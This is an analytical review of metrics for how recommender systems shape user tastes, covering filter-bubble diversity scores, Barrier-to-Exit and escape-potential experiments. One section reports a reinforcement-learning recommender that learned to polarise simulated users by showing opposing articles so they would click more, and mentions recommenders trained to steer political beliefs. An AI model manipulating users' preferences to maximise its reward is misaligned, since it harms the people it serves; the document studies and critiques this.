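The gap between individual and population change shrinks when users hold on to their initial opinions. If each user ends up halfway between the initial opinion and the item, the typical individual shift falls to 0.71, and the standard deviation across the population falls from 1 to 0.71. A survey could then detect that opinions had converged. In simulations where the recommender kept trying new items, Lanzetti and colleagues found that individual shifts were largest where the population changed least, but only when users were weakly attached to their initial opinions.

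The result also depends on the content having roughly the same spread as the opinions. In another simulation, the content was centred to one side of the users' opinions, and the whole population visibly moved towards it. All users in the model react in the same way and never influence each other, and the model uses no data from real users.

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) builds on this work with a model closer to TikTok. It has 500 simulated users with opinions between −1 and 1. They can like, dislike or ignore each video, and they watch videos on their side of the issue for longer. The recommender uses each user's likes and watch time, and what is popular with everyone. After 1,000 steps, Davidson and Ye score polarisation by how far opinions lie from the average, and radicalisation by the average squared opinion.

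Populations that began mostly neutral became more polarised. When the recommender relied heavily on what had worked before, the polarisation score rose by about 34% and the radicalisation score by about 69%. Populations that began in two opposing camps ended up slightly less polarised and less radicalised. Neither score measures how individual opinions change. If every user switched from opinion x to −x, both scores would stay the same, so individual opinions can shift a lot even when the scores are stable or falling.

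Two example runs also show how aggregate diversity can mislead. In one, a video position near the middle of the scale went viral, receiving over 100,000 more likes than any other, and opinions gathered close to it. In the other, the recommender relied more on its estimate of what each user would like. Likes were spread over more positions, but more users ended up near the extremes. The second outcome would look better to someone who measured only the spread of likes. These are single runs, but when Davidson and Ye repeated the simulation 50 times for each setting, they also found that viral content could reduce polarisation.

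### Steering with a varied slate

A recommender can also use variety to change a user's preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward. The recommender offered a user 30 political articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click.

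Each simulated user had a probability of clicking on each source. For a strongly left-wing user, the probability was 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for each of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a polarising effect, in which articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own. They based this on research suggesting that a large amount of opposing content on social media can polarise people.

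The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to learn what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the users more partisan. It then showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did not try to polarise the centrist user, who wasn't susceptible to the effect.

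This strategy would score well on diversity. Suppose the recommender shows a left-wing user four centrist and four left-wing articles, then seven right-wing articles, then fifteen left-wing ones. The entropy of all 30 is 0.90. If the recommender had shown only left-wing articles after the first eight, the entropy would have been 0.39. Comparing the first and second halves of the session would reveal narrowing, but only in the second half, after the right-wing articles had already polarised the user.

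Because the polarising effect was built into the simulation, the experiment shows that a recommender can learn to exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people. It also shows that a recommender can learn to do this even when the extra reward is small. A simple alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then repeated the source with the best record, got a similar number of clicks. The learning algorithm still learned the polarising strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

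An operator could also steer people on purpose. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained simulated recommenders with rewards for moving users' political beliefs in a chosen direction. Sparr presents this as a risk from future systems and does not claim to prove it happens now.

### Tastes that were narrow already

Diversity can also fall when nobody's tastes have changed. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) give the example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests others. They argue that nearly all diversity measures rest on the assumption that low diversity points to a flawed algorithm, but narrow recommendations may be accurate for this user.

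Suppose the app knows nothing about the user at first and shows equal numbers of videos from eight categories. The entropy of the slate is 2.08. Once the app has learned what the user watches, it shows 93% dog videos and 1% from each of the other categories, and the entropy drops to 0.39. The diversity of exposure has fallen by 81%, but the diversity of consumption was zero from the beginning, so a researcher with both records could see that the slate had narrowed towards an existing habit.

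The same process could explain part of the narrowing in the Spotify experiment. A listener who only enjoys true-crime podcasts might have tried several genres from the list of popular shows, but would have found true crime straight away on a personalised list. Less varied listening therefore doesn't show that personalisation changed what people like.

Akpinar and colleagues recommend asking how the recommendations would differ if the user had behaved differently or if the system had trained on different data. If the app would soon offer cooking videos to a dog lover who started watching them, its narrow recommendations probably reflect the user's choices. This approach separates the algorithm's influence from that of the user's current behaviour, but it can't show where that behaviour came from. Years of dog videos may have narrowed the dog lover's interests.

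### Tastes that settle with experience

People may also narrow what they consume as they learn what they enjoy. A new listener might try eight genres equally in her first month and discover that she likes only two. If she then splits her time evenly between those two, her entropy falls from 2.08 to 0.69, though she might have enjoyed them all along without knowing it. Nguyen explains the MovieLens result in a similar way.

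Age or a change in circumstances could have a similar effect. New parents may watch little except videos about infant sleep for a few months. Without a comparison group, a study that follows users from the day they join cannot separate the effect of the recommender from that of getting older and more experienced.

### Errors in measuring preferences

The same behaviour can come from different preferences. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, two students click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicks because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both and would recommend the same article on national politics next. Ratings can also mislead, for instance when a score displayed beside an item influences the user's own rating.

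Errors in measuring users' preferences can change aggregate diversity even if tastes stay fixed. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a population in which a minority prefers one item and the majority prefers another. The recommender receives a noisy signal about each user and recommends whichever item that user is more likely to prefer. When the signal is weak, the recommender has to rely on which preference is more common.

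Suppose the minority is 30% of users. With perfect measurement, the minority item makes up 30% of recommendations. Now suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for both groups. If the standard deviation of the errors is half the distance between the groups' average signals, the minority item's share falls to 27%. If it equals the full distance, the share falls to 17%. Recommendations have become more concentrated even though no one's tastes have changed. If the system later collects better data, the share will rise again, which could look as if the public's tastes had broadened.

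Errors can also push the minority item's share above the minority's share of the population. This happens when the system mistakes many majority users for minority ones. Haupt shows that, across all possible kinds of error, the item's share can be anything from zero to twice the minority's share of the population.

Haupt also states a theorem that rules this out whenever the errors are symmetric between the groups, but a simple case contradicts it. Suppose 30% of users like the minority item best, and the system receives a signal, "minority" or "majority", that is correct for 80% of the users in each group. The users with a "minority" signal then make up 38% of the population, with 24% belonging to the minority and 14% to the majority. Recommending the minority item to all of them is the best choice, because most of them prefer it. The item's share of recommendations is therefore 38%, higher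 than the 30% of users who like it best. The bell-curve result still holds, but symmetry alone does not guarantee that errors concentrate recommendations.

In that case, measurement error would hide concentration instead of creating a false alarm. Each user in the model receives a single item, so neither version describes the variety within one person's slate.

### Inferences from a diversity score

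If the entropy of someone's consumption changes, then the shares must have changed. A standard inequality from information theory gives the smallest possible change. With k categories and a total variation distance of T, the difference in entropy can be at most

T ln(k − 1) − T ln T − (1 − T) ln(1 − T)

for any T up to 1 − 1/k. The baking viewer's consumption entropy fell from 1.37 to 0.64 on a site with eight categories, so at least 15% of her viewing must have moved to a different category. The actual figure was 50%. The inference doesn't work in reverse, because constant entropy is compatible with anything from no movement to a complete change of categories.

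A fall in the diversity of exposure means that the site is offering a narrower selection, measured by the categories or features the researcher chose. This can happen whether or not anyone's tastes have changed.

To test whether recommenders change people's preferences, and not just the diversity of what they consume, a researcher could randomly assign people to different recommenders and later show everyone the same slate. If the groups still choose differently, the difference can't come from the current selection. It could still reflect what people have learned about particular items, so the test slate should include items that are new to everyone. Two groups could also choose different items but be equally diverse in their choices, so the researcher should compare which items they chose as well as how varied the choices were.

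## Barrier-to-Exit: how much effort it takes to show a changed taste

Few outside researchers can run such an experiment, because they don't control what a service recommends. Rakova and Chowdhury's Barrier-to-Exit is a proxy for the effort it takes to get a system to recognise a changed preference. Calculating it requires only a user's ratings and some information about the items.

Diversity scores don't measure this effort. Suppose a reader loses interest in thrillers. One bookshop's website stops recommending them after she gives two of them bad ratings, while another keeps recommending them for a year. Her recommendations could be equally varied on both sites, since the first might show biographies where the second shows thrillers. But getting away from thrillers would take her much more effort on the second site.

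### From ratings to a score

The calculation starts with the user's revealed preference for category i in period t:

cₜⁱ = Σⱼ mⱼⁱ × rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the user's rating of item j, and mⱼⁱ is the item's relevance to the category, from 0 to 1. The sum covers everything the user rated in that period. Suppose the reader gives five stars to a thriller with a relevance of 1, four stars to a crime novel with a relevance of 0.5, and three stars to a cookbook with a relevance of 0. Her revealed preference for thrillers is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7.

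The next step is to work out which values are unusual for this user. For each category, the researcher takes the revealed preferences from the current period and a fixed number of earlier ones, and calculates two thresholds:

upper threshold = mean + 2 × standard deviation

lower threshold = mean − 2 × standard deviation

The thresholds move as new periods enter the window and old ones leave it. Rystrøm interprets them as the rating behaviour that the recommender's model predicts for the user.

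An exit begins when the user's revealed preference for a category is above the upper threshold and ends when it is below the lower one. If these crossings happen in periods a and b, then

Barrier-to-Exit = Σ cₜⁱ, for all periods t between a and b

The table shows three exits, with the thresholds fixed at 10 and 4 for simplicity.

| Revealed preference in each period | Values between the crossings | Barrier-to-Exit |
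|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 7, 6, 3 | 9, 7, 6 | 22 |
| 12, 7, 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 12, 3 | none | no score |

These scores follow Rystrøm's version of the formula. Rakova and Chowdhury's original version includes the two crossing periods in the sum, which gives 37, 22 and 15. The difference matters most for the third reader, who changed without delay. She has the lowest score in the original version, as one would expect, but no score in Rystrøm's, so the people who found it easiest to leave a category are missing from the data.

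Both versions treat effort as an accumulation of ratings, so the time between ratings doesn't affect the score. If the second reader rated no thrillers for five years between the 7 and the 3, her score would still be 7. But a reader who rated twice as many books in every period, with the same mix of stars and categories, would have thresholds and a score twice as high.

The formula also has no term for recommendations. If the reader who tired of thrillers gave the same ratings on both websites, her Barrier-to-Exit would be the same, even though one stopped recommending thrillers almost immediately. The score describes how her ratings declined, and connecting that decline to the system's behaviour requires an assumption. Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge that a full analysis would require playing out scenarios in "counterfactual worlds", and present their formula as one possible proxy.

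### Thresholds averaged over categories

The worked example leaves out a step. Both papers calculate thresholds for each category, then average them over all categories and compare each revealed preference with the averages. This is easy to overlook in Rystrøm's paper because it describes the thresholds as a user's range of preferences within a given category, although the formula for the score uses the averages.

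Averaging can produce an exit even when a taste hasn't changed. Suppose a reader rates books in two categories. Her revealed preference for thrillers stays near 20, with a standard deviation of 2. Her revealed preference for cookbooks starts near 4, climbs for a while, and settles near 44.

| | Before the climb | During the climb | After the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for cookbooks | 2 and 6 | 0 and 40 | 42 and 46 |
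| Thresholds for thrillers | 16 and 24 | 16 and 24 | 16 and 24 |
| Averaged thresholds | 9 and 15 | 8 and 32 | 29 and 35 |
| Position of thrillers, at 20 | above both | between | below both |

She rates thrillers as often and as highly as before, but by this test she has left the category. If the climb lasts three periods, her Barrier-to-Exit for thrillers is 60.

Averaging also excludes minor interests. Before the climb, her revealed preference for cookbooks stays well below the averaged upper threshold of 15. If she had lost interest in cooking then, the formula would have given her no score for it.

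Using each category's own thresholds would avoid these problems but create others. If the window contained only the values 12, 9, 7, 6 and 3, the mean would be 7.4 and the standard deviation 3.0, so the thresholds would be 13.4 and 1.4. Neither the 12 nor the 3 would cross them, despite the clear decline. No value in a window of fewer than six values can be more than two standard deviations from the window's mean.

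Rating irregularly would also make it harder to complete an exit. If someone's revealed preference for thrillers over six periods is 5, 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0, the lower threshold is about −2.8. Revealed preference can't fall below zero, so this person could never complete an exit. Neither paper states the length of the window, which makes it hard to judge how demanding the test was in practice.

### A demonstration on one MovieLens user

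Rakova and Chowdhury tried the measure on a single person, user 3841 in a public MovieLens dataset. They used tags as categories and plotted this user's Barrier-to-Exit for 16 of them, including "time travel", "satire" and "animation". For "violence" and "animation", they also plotted the raw ratings.

The demonstration shows that a researcher can calculate the score from real ratings, but not that a high score indicates a recommender that makes changed tastes hard to show, because there is no second recommender for comparison and no independent evidence that the user's tastes changed. Rakova and Chowdhury define the score of a whole recommender as the average over categories, so it depends on how the categories divide the catalogue. Their 16 tags include both "dark comedy" and "black comedy", so an average would count one taste twice.

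They don't claim more than this, and they warn in their conclusion that the measure doesn't easily generalise across users and is meant for one person at a time. They suggest that a service could show people their scores, explain its recommendations when a score gets too high, and let people adjust the thresholds themselves. That may be the most promising use of the measure, because a person looking at her own score for horror films knows whether she has lost interest in them, which a researcher looking at thousands of strangers' ratings doesn't know.

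### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

Rystrøm applied Barrier-to-Exit to many users of a commercial service, Amazon. He wanted to test a claim he takes from Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, that companies profit from predicting people's behaviour and that the surest way to predict it is to shape it. If so, Amazon would have had a reason to make its customers' tastes harder to change, and Barrier-to-Exit should have risen as its recommender became more sophisticated.

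People in the industry saw a commercial benefit in user effort long before this. Schafer, Konstan and Riedl (1999) argue in *Recommender Systems in E-Commerce* that customers grow more loyal as they teach a site what they want, because they would have to start over with a competitor. Rystrøm asks instead about the effort of leaving a category within a single shop.

Rystrøm's data cover 1998 to 2018 and come from a public collection of Amazon reviews. *Amazon Review Data (2018)* (Ni, 2018) lists 51,311,621 ratings for books, and Rystrøm puts the number of users at about 15 million. He kept only people with more than 20 ratings and added up their revealed preferences by quarter.

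Amazon's data don't include how relevant a book is to each category, so the study estimated relevance from how often categories occur together. A book labelled "thriller" and "horror" gets a high relevance to thrillers if those two labels usually appear on the same books. One rating can therefore count towards several related categories, and a reader's loss of interest in thrillers might also register as an exit from horror.

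The paper's percentages for the sample don't match its user counts:

| Group | Users | Share of 15 million users | Share given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 ratings | about 350,000 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| With a Barrier-to-Exit score | 50,626 | 0.34% | about 0.1% |

Rystrøm probably divided the number of users by the number of ratings, since dividing the two counts by 51 million ratings gives 0.7% and 0.1%. The count of 350,000 users looks right, because they averaged 43 ratings each, or about 15 million in total, which matches his statement that they supplied roughly 30% of all ratings. The error doesn't affect his estimate of the trend, and the sample is a tiny part of Amazon's customers either way. The main results table gives a slightly different number of users with a score, 51,208. They supplied 84,806 scores in 330 categories, and most had only one score.

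To estimate the trend, Rystrøm used a linear mixed-effects model:

ln(Barrier-to-Exit) = β₀ + β₁ × years since 1998 + β₂ × ln(ratings during the exit) + user effect + category effect + residual

The user and category effects allow some people and categories to have higher scores than others throughout the two decades. This matters because the mix of readers and books on Amazon changed over that time.

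He estimated β₁ at 0.018, meaning that scores grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over 20 years. The result is highly significant, but he points out that even small effects are significant in a sample this large. He estimated β₂ at 0.613, so doubling the number of ratings during an exit is associated with a 53% higher score (2^0.613 ≈ 1.53), a larger difference than 20 years of growth.

The growth also looks small in stars. In Rystrøm's plot, the logarithm of the typical score rose from about 1.15 to 1.5 over two decades, so the score itself rose from about 3.2 to 4.5, or 1.3 stars. A single four-star rating of a fully relevant book adds 4 to the score. The typical exit therefore involved about one book's worth of ratings between the crossings, at both the start and the end of the period.

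Estimated growth was still 1.8% a year after Rystrøm removed eight categories that fitted the model badly. A different kind of model, based on the gamma distribution, gave about 3% a year, but he draws no conclusion from it because its errors showed clear patterns.

### Explanations for the rise

Rystrøm writes that the results provide evidence that Amazon's recommender "has indeed made it more difficult to change preferences", but he also concedes that he found no "smoking gun". The concession is the better summary, and there is a reason for caution in the statistical model that he doesn't discuss.

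The model holds constant the number of ratings, which is the most natural measure of a reader's effort. If Amazon had made people rate twice as many books before they could leave a category, much of that increase would have shown up in the number of ratings and not in the yearly trend. Rystrøm reports no strong relation between the number of ratings and time, so by that measure, leaving a category took about as much effort in the later years as in the earlier ones.

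Barrier-to-Exit multiplies the stars in each rating by the book's relevance to the category the reader is leaving, then adds up the results. For a fixed number of ratings, it can grow only if the average product grows, which means that readers either gave more stars or rated books that were more relevant to that category.

The second possibility is consistent with Rystrøm's hypothesis, because a better recommender might keep tempting a reader with books close to her old taste. But it could also result from changes in how publishers or Amazon labelled books. If the average rating stayed at four stars while the average relevance rose from 0.5 to 0.715, scores would rise by 43%. More generous reviewing could have a similar effect. Scores could rise in any of these ways without anyone finding it harder to change, and the published results don't distinguish between them.

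Rystrøm had a good technical reason for including the number of ratings. He had planned a model without it, but that model's errors formed two upward-sloping bands, a sign that it didn't fit. Readers who rate more have higher scores almost automatically, so leaving out the number of ratings would have confused effort with enthusiasm for reviewing. The problem is in the measure itself, because it uses the same ratings as evidence of a person's taste and of the work needed to change it.

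Another problem is that Rystrøm has few scores from the early years, and he notes that these can have a large influence on the estimated trend. They may also be unusual, because slow exits can appear only in the later data. The data start in 1998, so an exit completed in 2000 can have begun no earlier than that, whereas one completed in 2018 could have lasted up to 20 years. Holding the number of ratings constant should remove part of this effect, but perhaps not all.

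Even without these problems, the trend alone would not show that the recommender caused the rise in Barrier-to-Exit. Amazon's recommender changed between 1998 and 2018, but so did its customers, its catalogue and the habits of online reviewers, so the same rise might have happened without a recommender. The study has no comparison group of readers who used Amazon without recommendations, or with random ones. It also has no earlier period for comparison, because its data start in the year Amazon introduced its method for recommending similar products.

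### What Amazon's ratings leave out

Barrier-to-Exit suits MovieLens better than Amazon. MovieLens collects ratings to make recommendations, so rating a film is a way of communicating with the system. On Amazon, reviews mainly help other customers choose, and Rystrøm thinks it plausible that the recommender learns mostly from purchases and browsing. Reviewing also takes more effort on Amazon, since most people probably review only what they have bought. The average MovieLens user has made about 740 ratings, compared with 43 for the active Amazon users in his sample.

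These channels were already separate in the early years of the data. As of May 1999, according to Schafer and colleagues, the "Customers who Bought" lists in Amazon's book section used purchase records. A feature called Book Matcher asked customers to rate books from "hated it" to "loved it" and used the ratings to recommend others. Public reviews, with one to five stars, belonged to a third feature. A customer could have used Book Matcher to show that she was tired of thrillers without writing a review.

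Ni's collection contains the reviews, product details, and lists of items that customers also viewed or bought. It doesn't include what Amazon recommended to each person. Researchers using it can't see most of what the recommender learned from a customer, or how it responded.

Low ratings create a problem on any site because even a single star adds to revealed preference. A reader who gives six thrillers one star each seems to dislike them, yet her revealed preference is 6, higher than the 5 of a reader who gives one thriller five stars.

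This can hide an exit. With a lower threshold of 4, someone who gives five thrillers a rating of 1 in one quarter is still above it, so the formula doesn't count her as having left the category. If she had rated no thrillers, she would have crossed the threshold. Subtracting 3 from each rating would turn her total into −10, which is a more sensible measure of her preference. But positive and negative ratings between the crossings could then cancel out, and the sum would no longer represent effort.

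### People and tastes without a score

Most users never receive a score. Even among the 350,000 people with more than 20 ratings, only about one in seven received one. Rystrøm therefore limits his conclusions to very active reviewers whose ratings changed in the required way. He argues that future measures should cover everyone, including people who buy books but never review them.

Only people who complete an exit get a score, which could also distort the trend. Suppose three readers try to leave a category and have scores of 10, 20 and 60, an average of 30. The recommender then starts showing the category so often that the third reader never gets below the lower threshold. She no longer has a score, so the average falls to 15 even though the barrier has become stronger. A researcher could check for this by also reporting how many people rose above the upper threshold and never fell below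 the lower one, though many of them would still like the category.

Barrier-to-Exit also applies only to tastes that fade. A taste that rises from below the lower threshold to above the upper one gets no score, so the baking viewer would have none for her new hobby, however strongly the site had encouraged it. If a recommender manipulated people by giving them new tastes, Barrier-to-Exit would detect this only where an old taste declined as a result, and the score would reflect only the decline.

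Entropy stayed the same for the man whose viewing moved from football to news. Barrier-to-Exit has an advantage here, because his declining interest in football might have produced a score if he had rated what he watched. But the score wouldn't show whether the site had resisted the change, encouraged it or played no part in it.

Barrier-to-Exit doesn't appear to be widely used, and no study since Rystrøm's seems to have applied it to another service. He describes a dilemma that may help explain this. A measure has to fit the service being studied, but it also has to work on other services to allow comparisons. He suggests audits with simulated users, or audits by the companies themselves, provided outsiders can verify the results.

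A company could measure Barrier-to-Exit more directly, because it knows what it recommended. It could count the ratings, clicks and skips between a user's first sign of lost interest in a category and the point where that category becomes less common in her recommendations. It would still have to decide what counts as a first sign, and it could test that choice by asking a sample of users when they lost interest.

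## Escape potential: what a recommender shows to users who try to explore

Researchers who lack a company's records can create their own users, make them behave in chosen ways, and record what the recommender shows them. Escape potential comes from experiments of this kind and, unlike Barrier-to-Exit, includes the recommender's response.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, introduced the first version, Bubble Escape Potential. Like Akpinar and colleagues, they object to diversity measures because a narrow slate may only reflect narrow tastes. In their view, a filter bubble is severe when a user tries to get out of it and still doesn't see varied content. They therefore run simulated users on the same recommender and compare those who explore with those who don't.

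### Explorers and reliant users

A large language model, software trained to produce text, simulates each user. Feng and colleagues took 200 people from two datasets, MovieLens-1M and Amazon Books, and had the model summarise each person's tastes in a written profile. The profile also sets how much the user interacts with recommendations (the activity level) and how many kinds of item the user tends to choose (the diversity level).

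Each simulated user then takes part in two runs of eight rounds, and the recommender retrains on the users' choices between rounds. In one run, the user is told to broaden their horizons and watch a few films that don't match their tastes, with the activity and diversity traits set to the highest level. In the other, the user is told to rely on the recommender and start with a few of its top-ranked films, with both traits set to the lowest level.

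For round t, the score is

BEPₜ = categories shown to explorers / categories shown to reliant users

where each total adds up the number of distinct categories that each user in the group was shown. The final score is the average over the eight rounds. Suppose there are only two users and two rounds. In the first round, the recommender shows them 12 and 10 categories as explorers, and 9 and 11 as reliant users, so the score is 22/20 = 1.1. If the totals in the second round are 24 and 16, the score is 1.5, and the average is 1.3. Feng and colleagues expect scores of at least 1 and interpret a lower score as a more severe bubble.

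A comparison of two recommenders motivates the measure. LightGCN learns from the network of links between users and items, while TiCoSeRec also uses the order in which users chose items. Diversity declined over the rounds under both, but giving LightGCN's users the instructions to explore affected diversity more than replacing LightGCN with TiCoSeRec did. A researcher who compared the two recommenders on different groups of people could therefore easily mistake a difference in behaviour for a difference between algorithms.

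### Accuracy and random recommendations

To measure accuracy, Feng and colleagues hid the last item each real person had chosen and checked whether the recommender put it in its top 20. On MovieLens, TiCoSeRec succeeded for 25.7% of people and had an escape score of 1.24, while random recommendations succeeded for 0.1% and had a score of 1.35. Across the other four recommenders, higher accuracy also broadly went with lower escape scores. On Amazon Books, the escape scores were closer together, at roughly 1.12 to 1.20.

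Feng and colleagues also replaced part of each list from LightGCN and TiCoSeRec with random items. The escape potential score fell slightly, reaching its lowest point when about 30% of the items were random, and returned to its original level at around 70%. They suggest that a little randomness may reinforce the recommender's existing biases.

Random items may well add proportionally more variety to the narrower lists, which would be a simpler explanation. Suppose explorers see 12 categories and reliant users see 9, for a score of 1.33. If random items add two categories to each list, the totals become 14 and 11, and the score drops to 1.27, although everyone now sees more variety. The score stays the same when diversity rises by the same proportion in both groups, which Feng and colleagues consider an advantage. Their plot of these runs shows only the ratio, so it can't show whether the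 narrower lists gained proportionally more.

### Why the random baseline scores 1.35

A random recommender ignores what users do, so explorers and reliant users should see equally varied lists. Its score should therefore be close to 1, the value that supposedly indicates the worst bubble. However, the random baseline had the highest score on MovieLens.

The most likely reason, which Feng and colleagues don't discuss, is that explorers looked at more films. Their simulation follows Agent4Rec, the simulator from *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Agent4Rec shows each user up to five pages of four films. A user's activity level helps determine when they stop browsing, and Feng and colleagues gave explorers the highest level and reliant users the lowest.

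A separate test of Agent4Rec indicates how strong this effect can be. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised the activity level of simulated MovieLens users from low to high without changing their tastes. The average number of pages viewed rose from 1.00 to 3.10. Raising the diversity level instead had almost no effect on how many pages they viewed.

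Longer lists contain more categories even when a recommender chooses at random. If each film belongs to one of 18 equally likely genres, 12 random films (three pages) cover 8.9 genres on average, and 20 films (five pages) cover 12.3, a ratio of 1.37, close to the published 1.35. Real MovieLens films can have several genres, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a few extra pages would be enough to produce a ratio of about this size.

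Consistent with this explanation, the random baseline's score fell from 1.35 to 1.20 when Feng and colleagues repeated the test with milder instructions for both groups. The baseline was equally random both times, so the change must have come from the simulated users. TiCoSeRec's score also fell, from 1.24 to 1.05. Escape scores depend on how strongly the researcher words the instructions, so scores from studies with different instructions aren't comparable.

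List length can also distort the ranking of recommenders. If a system chose at random from only six genres, 12 films would cover 5.3 of them on average and 20 films would cover 5.8, a ratio of 1.10. Neither this system nor the one with 18 genres responds to behaviour, but this one scores lower because its content is narrower. Without a correction for length, the measure partly reflects ordinary diversity, which it was meant to improve on. The published link between accuracy and escape could be real, but it needs to be checked with lists of equal length.

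### Variety and control

With equal lists, the random baseline would be close to 1, but a value of 1 could still mean different things. The table shows how many categories four hypothetical recommenders present to each group.

| Recommender | Explorers | Reliant users | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all 18 categories to everyone | 18 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Shows only comedies to everyone | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
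| Shows more to people who explore | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Also shows more to people who don't | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |

The first recommender confines no users, while the second confines all of them. The fourth is better than the third for reliant users and no worse for explorers, yet its score makes its bubble look more severe.

A score of 1 makes more sense as a measure of control. None of the three recommenders that score 1 lets users change how many categories they see. Earlier work measured control more directly. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) asks which items a user could get a system to recommend by changing their ratings. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) extends this to systems that choose partly at random, and calculates the highest probability of being recommended an item that a user could achieve:

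ρ*(u, i) = max P(system recommends item i to user u), over all changes to the ratings that the user is allowed to make

A recommender that picks one of 1,000 films at random shows each film with a probability of 0.1%, whatever the user does, so she could be shown any film but can't influence which one. Calculating how likely a user can make a given film to appear by choosing her ratings doesn't require simulated users, so it avoids assumptions about how people behave. But it requires access to the recommender's model, and the best possible sequence of ratings may be one that no real person would think of.

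### How well simulated users stand in for people

Feng and colleagues tested whether their simulated users could pick out items that the real person had chosen. The simulated users were right 68% of the time in both groups. They rated more generously than people did, giving one or two stars 5.5% of the time, compared with 16.4% in the real MovieLens data.

Zhang and colleagues found a more specific weakness in Agent4Rec. When half of the films offered were ones the real person had watched, 69% of the simulated user's picks were films that person had watched. When only a tenth were, the share fell to 21%, because the simulated users still picked about the same number of films.

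Kim and colleagues found that very active simulated users accepted films further from their stated tastes, apparently to keep browsing. Real people who rate many films on MovieLens tend to give lower ratings, which suggests that they are choosier. In an escape test, simulated users who accept too many films would make exploring look easier than it is, because a real explorer who disliked the unfamiliar films might soon give up. Outside recommendation, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who did tasks with an AI assistant, and finds the simulators too cooperative and too uniform.

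Feng and colleagues' design also doesn't support their conclusion that effort alone can't overcome the algorithm. They base this conclusion on the low escape scores of highly active people, but the simulation replaced everyone's activity level with the highest in one run and the lowest in the other. The difference in scores between active and inactive people must therefore come from something else, such as their tastes or the length of their rating histories.

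### Reversing a persona on three video platforms

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, extended the idea from simulated recommenders to three Chinese video platforms, Bilibili, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Kuaishou. They recorded two people, A and B, watching a total of 1,719 short videos, and an automated interviewer asked both about their habits. They then trained a model on the video, sound and interview data to predict how long each person would watch a given video.

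The model first used new accounts on Bilibili. Zhao and colleagues counted the distinct categories in each run of 50 recommended videos. After 800 videos, the count had fallen by 20% for persona A and by 40% for persona B.

For the escape test, the model watched 400 videos as A or B on an account that had adapted to that persona, and then another 400 with the behaviour reversed. In the reversed phase, if the model predicted that A's watch time for a video would be at the 90th percentile, it watched for a time at A's 10th percentile instead. It also watched videos that A would have skipped for a long time.

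Zhao and colleagues kept the name Bubble Escape Potential but replaced the ratio with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of shares are. If P and Q are the category shares in the two phases and M is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two phases have identical shares and 1 when they have no category in common. For the man whose viewing went from 50% football, 30% comedy and 20% news to 20%, 30% and 50%, the average shares are 35%, 30% and 35%, and the divergence is 0.096.

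| | Bilibili | Douyin | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Persona B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Persona A's divergence on Bilibili was 0.34. It would have that value if, for example, 34% of the videos in each phase came from categories absent from the other phase and the remaining categories had the same shares in both.

Bilibili had the highest score for both personas, even though its recommendations had narrowed considerably on the new accounts. These results are compatible because a platform can narrow its recommendations around a user's habits and still respond when those habits change. But Zhao and colleagues measured narrowing only on Bilibili, so it isn't clear whether Bilibili narrows its recommendations more or less than its competitors do.

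A diversity score could also miss changes in the categories recommended to persona A on Bilibili. The ten largest categories made up 50.5% of the videos before the reversal and 51.0% after it. But seven of the ten were new to the list, several of them related to music, and the share of comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25%.

This version of the score doesn't measure whether the user reached a broader range of content. If an account went from showing only comedies to showing only music, the divergence would be 1, the best possible result, although the account would be just as narrow as before. With the ratio used by Feng and colleagues, the same change would also score 1, but on that scale 1 is the worst result. The two scores can therefore rate the same recommender in opposite ways, even though they have the same name.

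### Noise and the missing control account

Two samples of videos will differ by chance even if nothing about the recommender or the user has changed. With k categories and n videos in each phase, the divergence expected from chance alone is about

(k − 1) / (4n ln 2)

The shares reported for persona A imply at least 35 categories on Bilibili after the reversal. With 35 categories and 400 videos per phase, the formula gives a noise level of about 0.03. With 100 categories it would be about 0.09, not far below Douyin's 0.11 for persona B. The formula assumes that videos are drawn independently, but feeds often show similar videos in succession, which would increase the noise.

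Platforms also change from day to day. If a music festival took place during the second phase, more music videos might appear regardless of what the account had watched, and the score would count them as escape. Zhao and colleagues don't report a run in which the persona stayed the same for both phases. Such a run would have measured the combined effect of chance and outside events.

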